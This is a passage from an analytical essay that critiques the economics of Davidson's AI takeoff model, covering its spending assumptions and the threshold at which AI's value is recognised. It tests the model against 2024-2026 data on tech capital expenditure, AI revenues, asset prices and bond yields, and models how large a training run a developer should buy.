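The ceiling on chip research has the same problem. Davidson assumes that semiconductor revenue grows towards $30 trillion and that the industry spends about a sixth of its revenue on research. That gives $5 trillion, but all the world's research cost only about $2 trillion, so he halves the figure to $2.5 trillion, or 3% of gross world product. The same steps would give about $0.8 trillion if revenue were $10 trillion.

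These inconsistencies probably have little effect on Davidson's forecasts. Even if chip spending started at $550 billion, the semiconductor industry's entire revenue, and grew 22% a year, it would take about 13 years to reach $10 trillion. Davidson says the model usually reaches full automation before then.

### Why the model leaves out willingness to pay

All the rates after recognition describe how fast suppliers could expand. Davidson assumes that buyers will by then want far more chips and researchers than anyone can provide, so he doesn't need to model how much they would pay. His example is a buyer who wanted $100 billion of AI chips in 2022. Nvidia, the main seller, had data centre revenue of about $10 billion that year, so the buyer couldn't have got them at any reasonable price. Someone who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI researchers would have had the same problem. More money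 draws some people out of other well-paid work, but training new experts still takes years.

Davidson also ignores rising prices. If salaries double and the number of researchers stays the same, investment in the model does not increase. Similarly, the model treats growth in spending on chips as growth in the number of chips, and growth in FLOP per dollar as improvement in each chip, so a "dollar" in the model is a fixed quantity of chips. Davidson admits that this part of his framework "feels conceptually confused", but defends it by saying he wants to know how much computation the world will have, whatever it costs.

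That makes sense if shortages set the pace, but it makes his rates hard to compare with real budgets. Epoch AI estimates growth in spending on a training run at 125%, well above Davidson's 97%. AI's value may already have been recognised, his rates may be too low, or buyers may be paying more for the same chips. Chip prices also affect how much a firm chooses to spend, as in Hao and Merrill's model.

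Davidson has since conceded, in reply to a reader who asked what happens to profit incentives when automation makes services cheaper, that leaving out those incentives is a significant weakness. He said that firms in the model don't choose their investment to maximise future profits. The model could go wrong, for example, if AI firms captured so little of the value they create that they couldn't raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after AI's value was recognised.

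A limit like that would remove most of the effect of recognition on the largest run. Davidson expected the run to cost about $4 billion by 2030. Growing at 97% a year, spending on it would reach $5 billion in less than three months and then stop growing. Without the limit, spending in the model could rise to around $1 trillion, 2.3 orders of magnitude more. Effective compute would still grow through better chips and algorithms, but initially at about 56% a year instead of 153%.

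How plausible this is depends on appropriability, the share of an investment's value that the investor can keep. When its value is recognised, AI could do $3 trillion of work a year, and $5 billion is less than 0.2% of that. A firm that kept even 1% of the $3 trillion for one year would earn $30 billion. But competitors could force prices down to the cost of running the models, and businesses might take years to adopt AI that they could use straight away. Either could leave a firm with very little income before a better model replaced its own. Davidson's assumption that supply sets the pace holds only if firms can expect to keep enough of the value to continue outbidding one another for chips.

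### What sets off the switch

The 6% threshold can make recognition come earlier when a forecaster raises her estimate of the compute needed for the hardest tasks. Suppose she decides that the hardest cognitive tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP of effective compute instead of 10³⁶, but still thinks that the easiest 20% need 10³². Her date for recognition should stay the same, because she has learned nothing new about easy tasks, but the model moves it about two and a half years earlier.

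A critic of the model traced this to a few lines of its code. The code works out the requirement for every share of tasks from just two numbers, the requirement for full automation, T, and the effective FLOP gap, G. It takes the seventh root of the gap, u = G^(1/7), and divides T by different powers of u:

- 50% of tasks: T / u⁴
- 20% of tasks: T / u⁷
- 10% of tasks: T / u^8.5
- 5% of tasks: T / u^9.5
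- the very first tasks: T / u^10.5

Since u⁷ equals G, the 20% requirement is always T / G, as intended, and the 5% requirement is smaller than that by a factor of u^2.5. When the forecaster raises T to 10³⁹ and keeps T / G at 10³², the gap widens from 10⁴ to 10⁷ and u rises from 3.7 to 10. The factor u^2.5 rises from 27 to 316, so the 5% requirement falls almost twelvefold. The requirement for 6%, the point at which AI's value is recognised, falls about tenfold.

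The critic's replacement fixes the lower requirements as fractions of the requirement for automating a fifth of tasks: 14% of it for a tenth of tasks, 3.7% for a twentieth and 1% for the first tasks. These fractions reproduce Davidson's curve at his standard settings. The table shows how each version changes when the requirement for full automation rises.

| Share of tasks | Standard settings | Raised, Davidson's code | Raised, replacement code |
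|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ | 5 × 10³⁶ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| First tasks | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ |

With the replacement, the date of recognition no longer depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. That seems right for the critic's example, AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). AlphaStar was about the same size as the early language model GPT-1 but took some 10,000 times more computation to train. This might suggest that language models can handle the easy tasks while the hardest ones need enormous amounts of trial and error, but it would not be a reason to expect AI to do the easy tasks sooner.

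However, the replacement also makes an arbitrary assumption. It sets the 50% requirement as a weighted average of the requirements for 20% and 100%, with a weight of about 0.5% on the 100% requirement. That requirement is so much larger that even this tiny weight determines the average. The 50% requirement therefore rises by the full factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of about 20 in Davidson's code.

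Davidson wanted one number to describe the whole curve, so he made the distance from the first tasks to 20% half as long as the distance from 20% to 100%, measured in orders of magnitude. He guessed that the lower part is at least as long as the upper part, but he chose a shorter one because some users of the model would want to assume that full automation takes only 10³⁰ FLOP and that 20% takes four orders of magnitude less. A lower part of equal length would then put 1% of tasks at 10²² FLOP, which developers had passed years earlier. That would mean AI could already have added more than $500 billion a year to the economy, but its revenues were far below that.

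So the date of recognition depends partly on a compromise that keeps the model usable. If Davidson had followed his own guess and doubled the lower part of the curve at the standard settings, the 6% requirement would have fallen about 20-fold. That change is larger than the one in the critic's example and would presumably make recognition happen more than two and a half years earlier.

The curve causes the opposite problem when the gap is small. Suppose AI that can do 20% of tasks needs only one algorithmic trick to do all the others. The gap and u are then both close to 1, so every task has nearly the same requirement. Recognition comes about three years later than in the standard case, by which time AI is almost ready to do everything. With the critic's code, the date of recognition doesn't change.

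Both versions still make recognition depend on what AI can do, but investors' beliefs about AI can change at other times. Davidson says recognition will probably come from impressive demonstrations, well before AI earns trillions. A demonstration could persuade investors when AI can do 2% of tasks, or fail to persuade them at 10%. Chip makers, governments and AI companies could also recognise AI's value years apart, whereas the model moves them all to the faster rates together.

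Investors can also lose confidence. AI might take over the easy tasks quickly and then stall because the harder ones need data that nobody has. Investment could then fall, and full automation would come much later even if it needed little computation. The model can't produce this outcome, because spending never returns to the slower rates once AI's value is recognised.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's comments on Davidson's work, proposes starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following ten years. That would be a reasonable check on the rates before AI's value is recognised, but it couldn't test the threshold or the faster rates, because Davidson estimates that AI in 2022 could still do less than 1% of tasks.

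## What spending and asset prices show about recognition so far

In Davidson's model, the whole world switches to faster spending on a single date. If that date has passed, company accounts and financial markets should show it. Managers who raise their estimate of what AI is worth will build more data centres, and investors who agree will pay more for shares in AI companies. Interest rates may also rise, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.

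### Spending and revenue up to late 2026

The first clear jump in spending came in 2024. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five companies that build most AI infrastructure. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025.

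Oracle is much smaller than the other four companies, and most counts leave it out. The table below compares the four companies' 2022 spending with their plans for 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026) has tracked through the year in *Follow the CAPEX*. The last column comes from a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The report also puts the four companies' operating cash flow over the same nine months at $498 billion, almost all of which went to capital expenditure.

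| $ billion | 2022 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Spent January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 200 | 220 | 176 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | 132 |
| Microsoft | 24 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 106 |
| Meta | 31 | 115 to 135 | 135 to 145 | 83 |
| Total | 150 | over 640 | 720 to 740 | 497 |

Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion for the nine months. This differs from the other count, probably because the two treat leased equipment differently. The companies' planned spending rose by about $90 billion between January and October, even after Microsoft cut $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

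The next table adds revenue for Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, and for two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Financial Times put the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays the newspaper's count for the third quarter. Nvidia publishes its own sales. OpenAI is private, and its figure comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* describes the accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed before selling shares to the public in November. US rules require companies going public to have their annual accounts audited, but not their interim ones.

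| Measure | A year earlier | Latest | Continuous growth | Basis of latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four, full year | $410 billion | $720 to $740 billion | 56% to 59% | Company plans |
| The same, July to September | $113 billion | $207 billion | 61% | Unaudited |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue, quarter to late October | $51 billion | $107.6 billion | 74% | Unaudited |
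| OpenAI revenue, July to September | over $3.3 billion | $10 billion | just under 110% | Unaudited, unnamed source |
| Anthropic revenue, January to June | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | 264% | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |

Anthropic's annual revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled.

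OpenAI's revenue is harder to follow. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company cut its estimate of annual recurring revenue from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of an accounting change. Two months later, the figure was still about $50 billion and the company was nearly 20% below its projections for the quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also calculate revenue differently, so comparing their totals can mislead.

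### Testing the 22% assumption

After their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, which is continuous growth of 57%. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so growth to 2025 was about 49%. Davidson's central estimate for growth in chip production after recognition was 22%, and he said he would be surprised by anything above 40%.

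He was estimating how many chips the industry could make, and these are budgets in current dollars, so this doesn't refute him. The budgets also cover buildings, power supply and, at Amazon, warehouses, but buildings distort the growth rate only if their share of the budget is changing. Nvidia's data-centre sales, which include no buildings, grew faster than the budgets did.

Higher prices are a better defence of Davidson's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.8%, so the cost of making what it sells is only about a quarter of its revenue. Prices that far above cost can change a lot without any change in output. If the four budgets grow by 58% this year, prices would have to rise by 43% to leave real growth of 22%, or by 20% to leave real growth of 40%.

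Comparing computation instead of dollars partly avoids this problem, because a price rise lowers FLOP per dollar. If FLOP per dollar followed Epoch AI's trend of 40% growth, the computation these budgets bought grew by about 98%. For the number of chips to have grown by only 22%, the average chip's performance would have had to more than double within the year. That seems unlikely, though the calculation assumes that a trend dating from 2023 held through the recent shortages.

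Davidson's estimate could also be right if AI companies are taking factory capacity from other buyers. A chip maker can produce fewer phone processors and more AI chips, so AI purchases can grow by 58% while the industry's total output grows by 22%. This can't go on for long, because once AI chips take up most of the advanced capacity, their output can't grow much faster than the industry's.

 

Nvidia's data-centre sales now exceed $100 billion a quarter, the size of the order that Davidson thought nobody could fill in 2022. Higher prices may account for some of that, but supply has still expanded much faster than he thought likely.

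We still can't use the fast growth in these budgets to date recognition within his model. Chip production in the model grows by about 20% a year before recognition and 22% after it, and a rate of 58% is far above both.

### AI revenue and the 6% threshold

Davidson's threshold for recognition is 6% of cognitive tasks, or about $3 trillion of work a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. That is a pace of $108 billion a year, less than 4% of the $3 trillion.

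Revenue understates the work AI does, because AI can be much cheaper than the people it replaces. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that renting enough computation to match a human brain already cost about $10 an hour. If customers pay 10 cents for each dollar of wages they save, $108 billion of revenue corresponds to $1.1 trillion of work, or about 2% of the world's pay. They would have to pay less than 4 cents for the same revenue to correspond to 6% of the world's pay. But much of this revenue comes from people using chatbots for things that nobody was paid to do. The $108 billion leaves out AI sold by Google, Microsoft and others.

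Customer numbers suggest that adoption is widespread but that customers may still spend little relative to their size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations now pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, up from fewer than 1,000 twelve months earlier. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that they include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. For companies of that size, $100,000 a year is a small expense, roughly the cost of one employee.

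This evidence doesn't settle whether AI has passed the threshold, which depends on what AI could do within a year if businesses made it a priority. Davidson warns that economic measures lag behind capabilities. It is clearer that the companies were acting on what they expected AI to earn later, because capital expenditure took off in 2024, when Anthropic earned only $386 million.

### Inferring beliefs from investment

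Economists can estimate people's expectations about AI from what they do, a method called revealed preference. A company that buys $1 billion of chips with a useful life of four years presumably expects to earn back the $1 billion plus a return within that time. Its spending therefore gives a minimum estimate of how valuable it thinks AI will be.

Wachter and Wachter apply this method to the five companies' capital expenditure. They treat AI as one sector of the economy, whose output Y depends on its productivity z and its capital K:

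Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

In the model, α is 1/3, and the sector adds capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover annual depreciation of 25% and the 15% return that investors require. Under this rule, the best amount of capital is proportional to the sector's productivity.

Suppose that productivity jumps by a factor m just before 2024. The sector then has to raise its capital from K₀ to mK₀. To keep the arithmetic simple, Wachter and Wachter assume that it does this in the first year and spends the next three years replacing what wears out. With δ for the depreciation rate, spending over the four years is

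total = δK₀ + (m − 1)K₀ + 3δmK₀

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out, their capital stock K₀ was $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter put total spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which implies that the companies are investing as if AI had made the sector about 2.7 times as productive (m ≈ 2.7). The required return, assumed to be 15%, cancels out of the calculation, so a lower rate would give the same result.

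The value of m depends on uncertain inputs. The total includes $1,090 billion for 2027, which Wachter and Wachter estimated from contracts and other commitments because no company had issued a plan for that year. If spending in 2027 only matches the $755 billion they use for 2026, m falls to 2.4. The $155 billion starting point matters more. If half of it had nothing to do with AI and stayed constant, m rises to 4.4. Calculated separately for each company, m ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

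Wachter and Wachter caution that they estimated what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies raised their investment to about 1.5% of US GDP and laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. The same method would also have found a large jump in productivity during that boom. AI investment is on course for 2.4% of GDP in 2026. Rivalry could also push spending above what AI is worth if each company expects to win customers that only one of them can have.

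The timing of the spending fits repeated revisions of expectations better than a single change. In standard models where rapid expansion costs extra, investment grows fastest right after good news and then slows. The five companies' spending has accelerated every year since 2023. Wachter and Wachter suggest that factory lead times and power shortages may explain this, and Microsoft's late deliveries support that explanation. But the four largest companies added $90 billion to their 2026 plans within ten months, which suggests that managers were still raising their estimates or paying higher prices.

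### What happens if no further jump comes

Wachter and Wachter then allow for up to two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

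Only the first row of the table follows from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, so the table's probabilities are not a market forecast.

The first row also shows the risk of extending the recent trend. Even if the 2.7-fold jump was real, investment falls from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion a year, because the companies have finished building and only need to replace what wears out. Spending can therefore drop by 60% without anyone having made a mistake, which Davidson's one-way switch doesn't allow.

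Wachter and Wachter use share prices for the years after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were 1.06% of share prices. Investors who require a real return of about 8% would accept so little only if they expected dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of another 2.7-fold jump produces growth of that size. This step is weaker than the first because Wachter and Wachter attribute the expected growth of the whole market to AI. They also leave out share buybacks, through which many companies return cash to their owners, so 7% is probably too high.

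### What interest rates add

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for the same beliefs in the bond market. Their argument, which they first published in 2023, concerns real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. A standard formula for this is

r = ρ + γg

where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 2% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2.5% gives a real rate of 4.5%, and expected growth of 10% gives 12%.

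In this argument, people who think AI may kill everyone also have less reason to save, and each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about a percentage point to the real interest rate. Long-term real rates should therefore be high if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that these rates were low and concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI soon.

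Real rates are still far below 12%. Wachter and Wachter give the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds as 2.7% in May 2026, but they don't take this as evidence against large expectations, because in their model AI barely moves the rate on a safe bond. Even if AI made up the whole economy, a 4% yearly chance of a jump would raise that rate by only about half a percentage point for moderately cautious investors. With AI at 8% of output, the rise is less than 0.2 percentage points.

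The two arguments differ mainly in how they treat uncertainty. Someone who is sure of becoming rich has no use for a safe bond, but someone with a small chance of it each year still wants one, because it pays out in the years when they don't become rich. Shares pay best when people are already rich, so investors demand a higher return to hold them, about three percentage points more in the case where AI is the whole economy. A real yield of 2.7% is therefore good evidence against a confident belief in explosive growth, but weak evidence against a belief that it might happen.

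In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one above, that means investors lowered their expectations of growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or vast abundance had become less likely.

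This finding is hard to reconcile with dating recognition to 2024, when the largest technology companies were sharply raising their budgets. One explanation is that prices respond only to surprises, so an impressive model can lower yields if investors had expected a better one. Another, from Wachter and Wachter, is that faster growth makes government debt easier to repay, so investors may accept a lower yield because default is less likely. They think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in US rates, which is enough to hide the effect of AI while the sector is small. But other news also moves bond yields over a few weeks, and a study of a small number of releases can't fully remove its effect.

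A rise in yields is just as hard to interpret. Khaleej Times reports that yields were rising in October 2026 and that this made investors more cautious about AI companies. On Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument, hopes of faster growth could have caused the rise, but so could inflation or heavy government borrowing.

### Why recognition comes at different times

Managers at the largest technology companies could act first because they saw their customers' orders early and paid for data centres out of profits, without having to persuade outside investors. Finance.ua reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, so their budgets now depend partly on what outside investors believe.

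Those investors have sent mixed signals. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their third-quarter results. A few weeks later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest public share offering on record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that investors and staff could still claim. Its last private funding round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares opened their first day of trading 34% above the offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

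Shareholders may have been optimistic about AI in both cases but disagreed about who would profit from it. A share price reflects only the part of AI's value that one company can keep. Alphabet's shares fell 13% partly because its AI answers were earning less from advertising than ordinary search results, but advertising revenue is a poor measure of how useful the answers are. Share prices also move too quickly to date recognition. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

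Bondholders have less reason to respond even if they agree with the managers. A company that succeeds pays them no more than one that merely survives, so they care mostly about the risk of default. The rate on government bonds depends on growth in the whole economy, and Wachter and Wachter put the AI sector at only about 3% of output before the boom. Hopes of future wealth raise interest rates only if enough people save less or borrow more because of them, and most households could use AI every day without changing how much they save.

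Governments respond to voters and generals as well as to investors. A military demonstration could therefore prompt them to act before AI earns much, or a budget dispute could delay them for years after companies have spent trillions.

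## When a training run pays for the firm that funds it

A developer planning its next training run has to estimate how much more it would earn from a larger run than from a smaller one, and whether the difference would cover the cost of the extra computation. It does not need to estimate the value of AI as a whole. The simplest model of this decision has one firm, one run and no rivals.

### The best size for a run

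Suppose that a run using C units of computation earns the firm A × C^b before its model goes out of use. A measures how much the firm can get from customers. (It is not the A of the research equation, which stood for the level of a technology.) The exponent b lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of computation adds less than the one before. If a unit costs p, then

profit = A × C^b − p × C

By the last-dollar rule, the best size is where one more unit earns exactly p, so b × A × C^(b−1) = p. Solving for C gives

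C* = (bA / p)^(1/(1−b))

Multiplying both sides of the condition by C* gives p × C* = b × (A × C*^b). The left side is what the firm spends and the term in brackets is the value it captures, so the firm spends a share b of that value and keeps the rest.

The invented firm in the earlier sections, which earned a√M from a budget of M, corresponds to b = 0.5. Its coefficient a combined demand with the price of computation, and the new version separates the two. The numbers in the table are illustrative and also use b = 0.5. Only the starting price has some basis in fact. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, or about $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP.

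| Case | A | Price of 10²⁶ FLOP | Best size (10²⁶ FLOP) | Spending | Value captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $400 million | $100 million | 4 | $400 million | $800 million |
| Price halves | $400 million | $50 million | 16 | $800 million | $1.6 billion |
| A doubles | $800 million | $100 million | 16 | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Both | $800 million | $50 million | 64 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion |

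Halving the price of computation quadruples the amount the firm buys and doubles its spending. Doubling A quadruples both computation and spending. A forecaster who held spending at $400 million would expect the halved price to double the computation in the run, but the firm would quadruple it.

Better algorithms act like cheaper chips, because they also lower the price of effective compute. In continuous growth rates, the firm's spending follows

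g(spending) = [g(A) + b × (g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency))] / (1 − b)

With b = 0.5, the growth rate of spending is the sum of the growth rates of the two technologies plus twice the growth rate of A. FLOP per dollar has been growing at 40% a year, and threefold yearly progress in algorithms adds 110%. With A constant, these would raise spending by 150% a year, compared with the 125% at which spending on training runs has actually grown. The model can therefore account for the recent growth in budgets without any rise in A. This doesn't measure demand, because 0.5 is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat growing budgets as proof that customers will pay more for the same capability.

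Suppose chips stop getting cheaper. If each trend is extended separately, training compute growth slows from 165% to 125%, or 3.5-fold a year. In the model, spending growth also falls by 40 percentage points, because a larger run has become a worse purchase, and training compute grows at 85%, or 2.3-fold a year. Because spending, chip progress and demand move together, a forecaster who extends each separately will underestimate the effect of a change in any of them.

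### How fast returns diminish

The size of these effects depends on b. If A doubles, spending rises 2.4-fold when b is 0.2, fourfold when it is 0.5 and 32-fold when it is 0.8. If b is 1 or more, the formula gives no best size, and the firm expands until it runs out of chips, money or customers.

Some evidence supports modelling AI capability as a power of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses one set of training methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. The paper measures or estimates each model's time horizon and finds that a single slope on a logarithmic scale fits both families well over about four orders of magnitude. Returns levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained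 every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between data and model size varied. Adjusting for this improved the fit.

This slope describes capability, whereas b describes how much more customers pay as C grows. A customer might pay little extra for an AI that can do four-hour tasks instead of two-hour ones, or might pay ten times as much because the better AI can do a whole job. If time horizon grows as C^γ and payment grows as the horizon to the power s, then b = γ × s. Technical tests can estimate γ, but s depends on how businesses use the model, and it could change suddenly as AI becomes reliable enough for a new kind of work.

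### What the rest of the computing budget buys

In the model, the firm pays for one run, but developers pay for much more. Epoch AI has broken down the total expenses of three companies. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections and are less certain than those for the other two companies, which come from their listing documents.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
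|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (in the row above) | 27% | 15% |
| Revenue, for comparison | 46% | 17% | 9% |

Denain and Wu found that final runs account for only a small part of the first row. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after a failure. The 22.6% estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on Hailuo, its video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million.

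Experiments change the best size of a training run only if their cost grows with the size of the run. A fixed cost affects only whether the project is worth doing. The firm in the table's first row could spend up to $400 million on experiments and still find the project worthwhile. If each dollar spent on the final run required nine more on experiments, computation would in effect cost ten times as much, and with b = 0.5 the best run would be one hundredth the size.

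But experiments also make the final model better. If E is experiment compute, the firm might earn A × C^b × E^c. Under the last-dollar rule, it would spend a share b of those earnings on the final run and a share c on experiments, or c/b dollars on experiments for each dollar on the final run. OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute for each dollar on final runs in 2024. Since b + c has to stay below 1 for a best size to exist, that ratio would put b below 0.1. The 0.5 in the worked example therefore makes more sense as b + c, with C as all the compute that goes into a model. The arithmetic is the same. OpenAI's ratio probably overstates c, though, because some of its 2024 experiments will have helped models released years later.

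A forecaster would have trouble finding the data to fit this version. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve by publishing figures, and one of them is how research spending is split between people, data, experiments and the AI systems used in research.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, these shares were 44% and about 52%. The research share rose even though revenue grew 14-fold.

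Anthropic uses one shared pool of chips for research, training and serving customers, and it reports that customers want more than the pool can supply. The chips it uses for experiments could therefore have earned money instead. Customers paid Anthropic about $6.80 for each dollar of compute that served them. An extra dollar of compute would have earned less than this average, but counting the lost revenue, a training run probably cost Anthropic well above the rental price of the chips. Anthropic still gave most of its chips to research, which suggests its managers expect future models to earn much more.

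### Why GPT-5 took a smaller run than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute, the first time this had happened between one GPT model and the next. Had OpenAI kept to its usual hundredfold increase per generation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

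OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. But the return on different kinds of training had changed. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to be useful. Until late 2024, most used about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

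Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost only another $4 million and improve the model at least as much. Under the last-dollar rule, the developer should put money into post-training until an extra dollar there no longer achieves more than one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the old performance with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

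This explains why a smaller run could be good enough, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training a very large model takes many experiments and specially made data, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and computing power for the experiments. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. In Transformer's article, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

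A large model also costs more to run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists OpenAI's prices for that model as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices of the older GPT-4o. Lockwood thinks the model's size is the likely reason. Epoch AI isn't sure how much the cost of running a large model mattered for GPT-5, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller, cheaper one.

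The size of the largest run is therefore partly a choice. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the size of OpenAI's final training runs would have seen a collapse in 2025, during a boom. The dip may also be brief. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training spending would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. Post-training would then cost as much as pre-training, and the cheap gains would be over. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason.

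### How soon a model is overtaken

In the one-firm model, A covers everything a run earns until the AI model it produces goes out of use. If customers pay at a steady rate, halving the time the AI model is in use halves A, and with b = 0.5 the best budget falls to a quarter of what it was.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for four months. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products in that time and spent about $4 billion on computation to serve users, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Non-research staff cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before paying for research and before giving Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an earlier deal.

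OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months as the leading model to earn that back. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months.

Both the cost and the revenue in this comparison are rough. Some of the research behind GPT-5 was done for earlier models, and counting it would raise the cost. Some of the $5 billion will also help later models, and leaving that share out would lower the cost. The revenue includes older products that people would have paid for anyway. Sevilla and colleagues offer the comparison as an illustration, and also argue that a model can be worth training at a loss if it attracts customers and investors for the next one.

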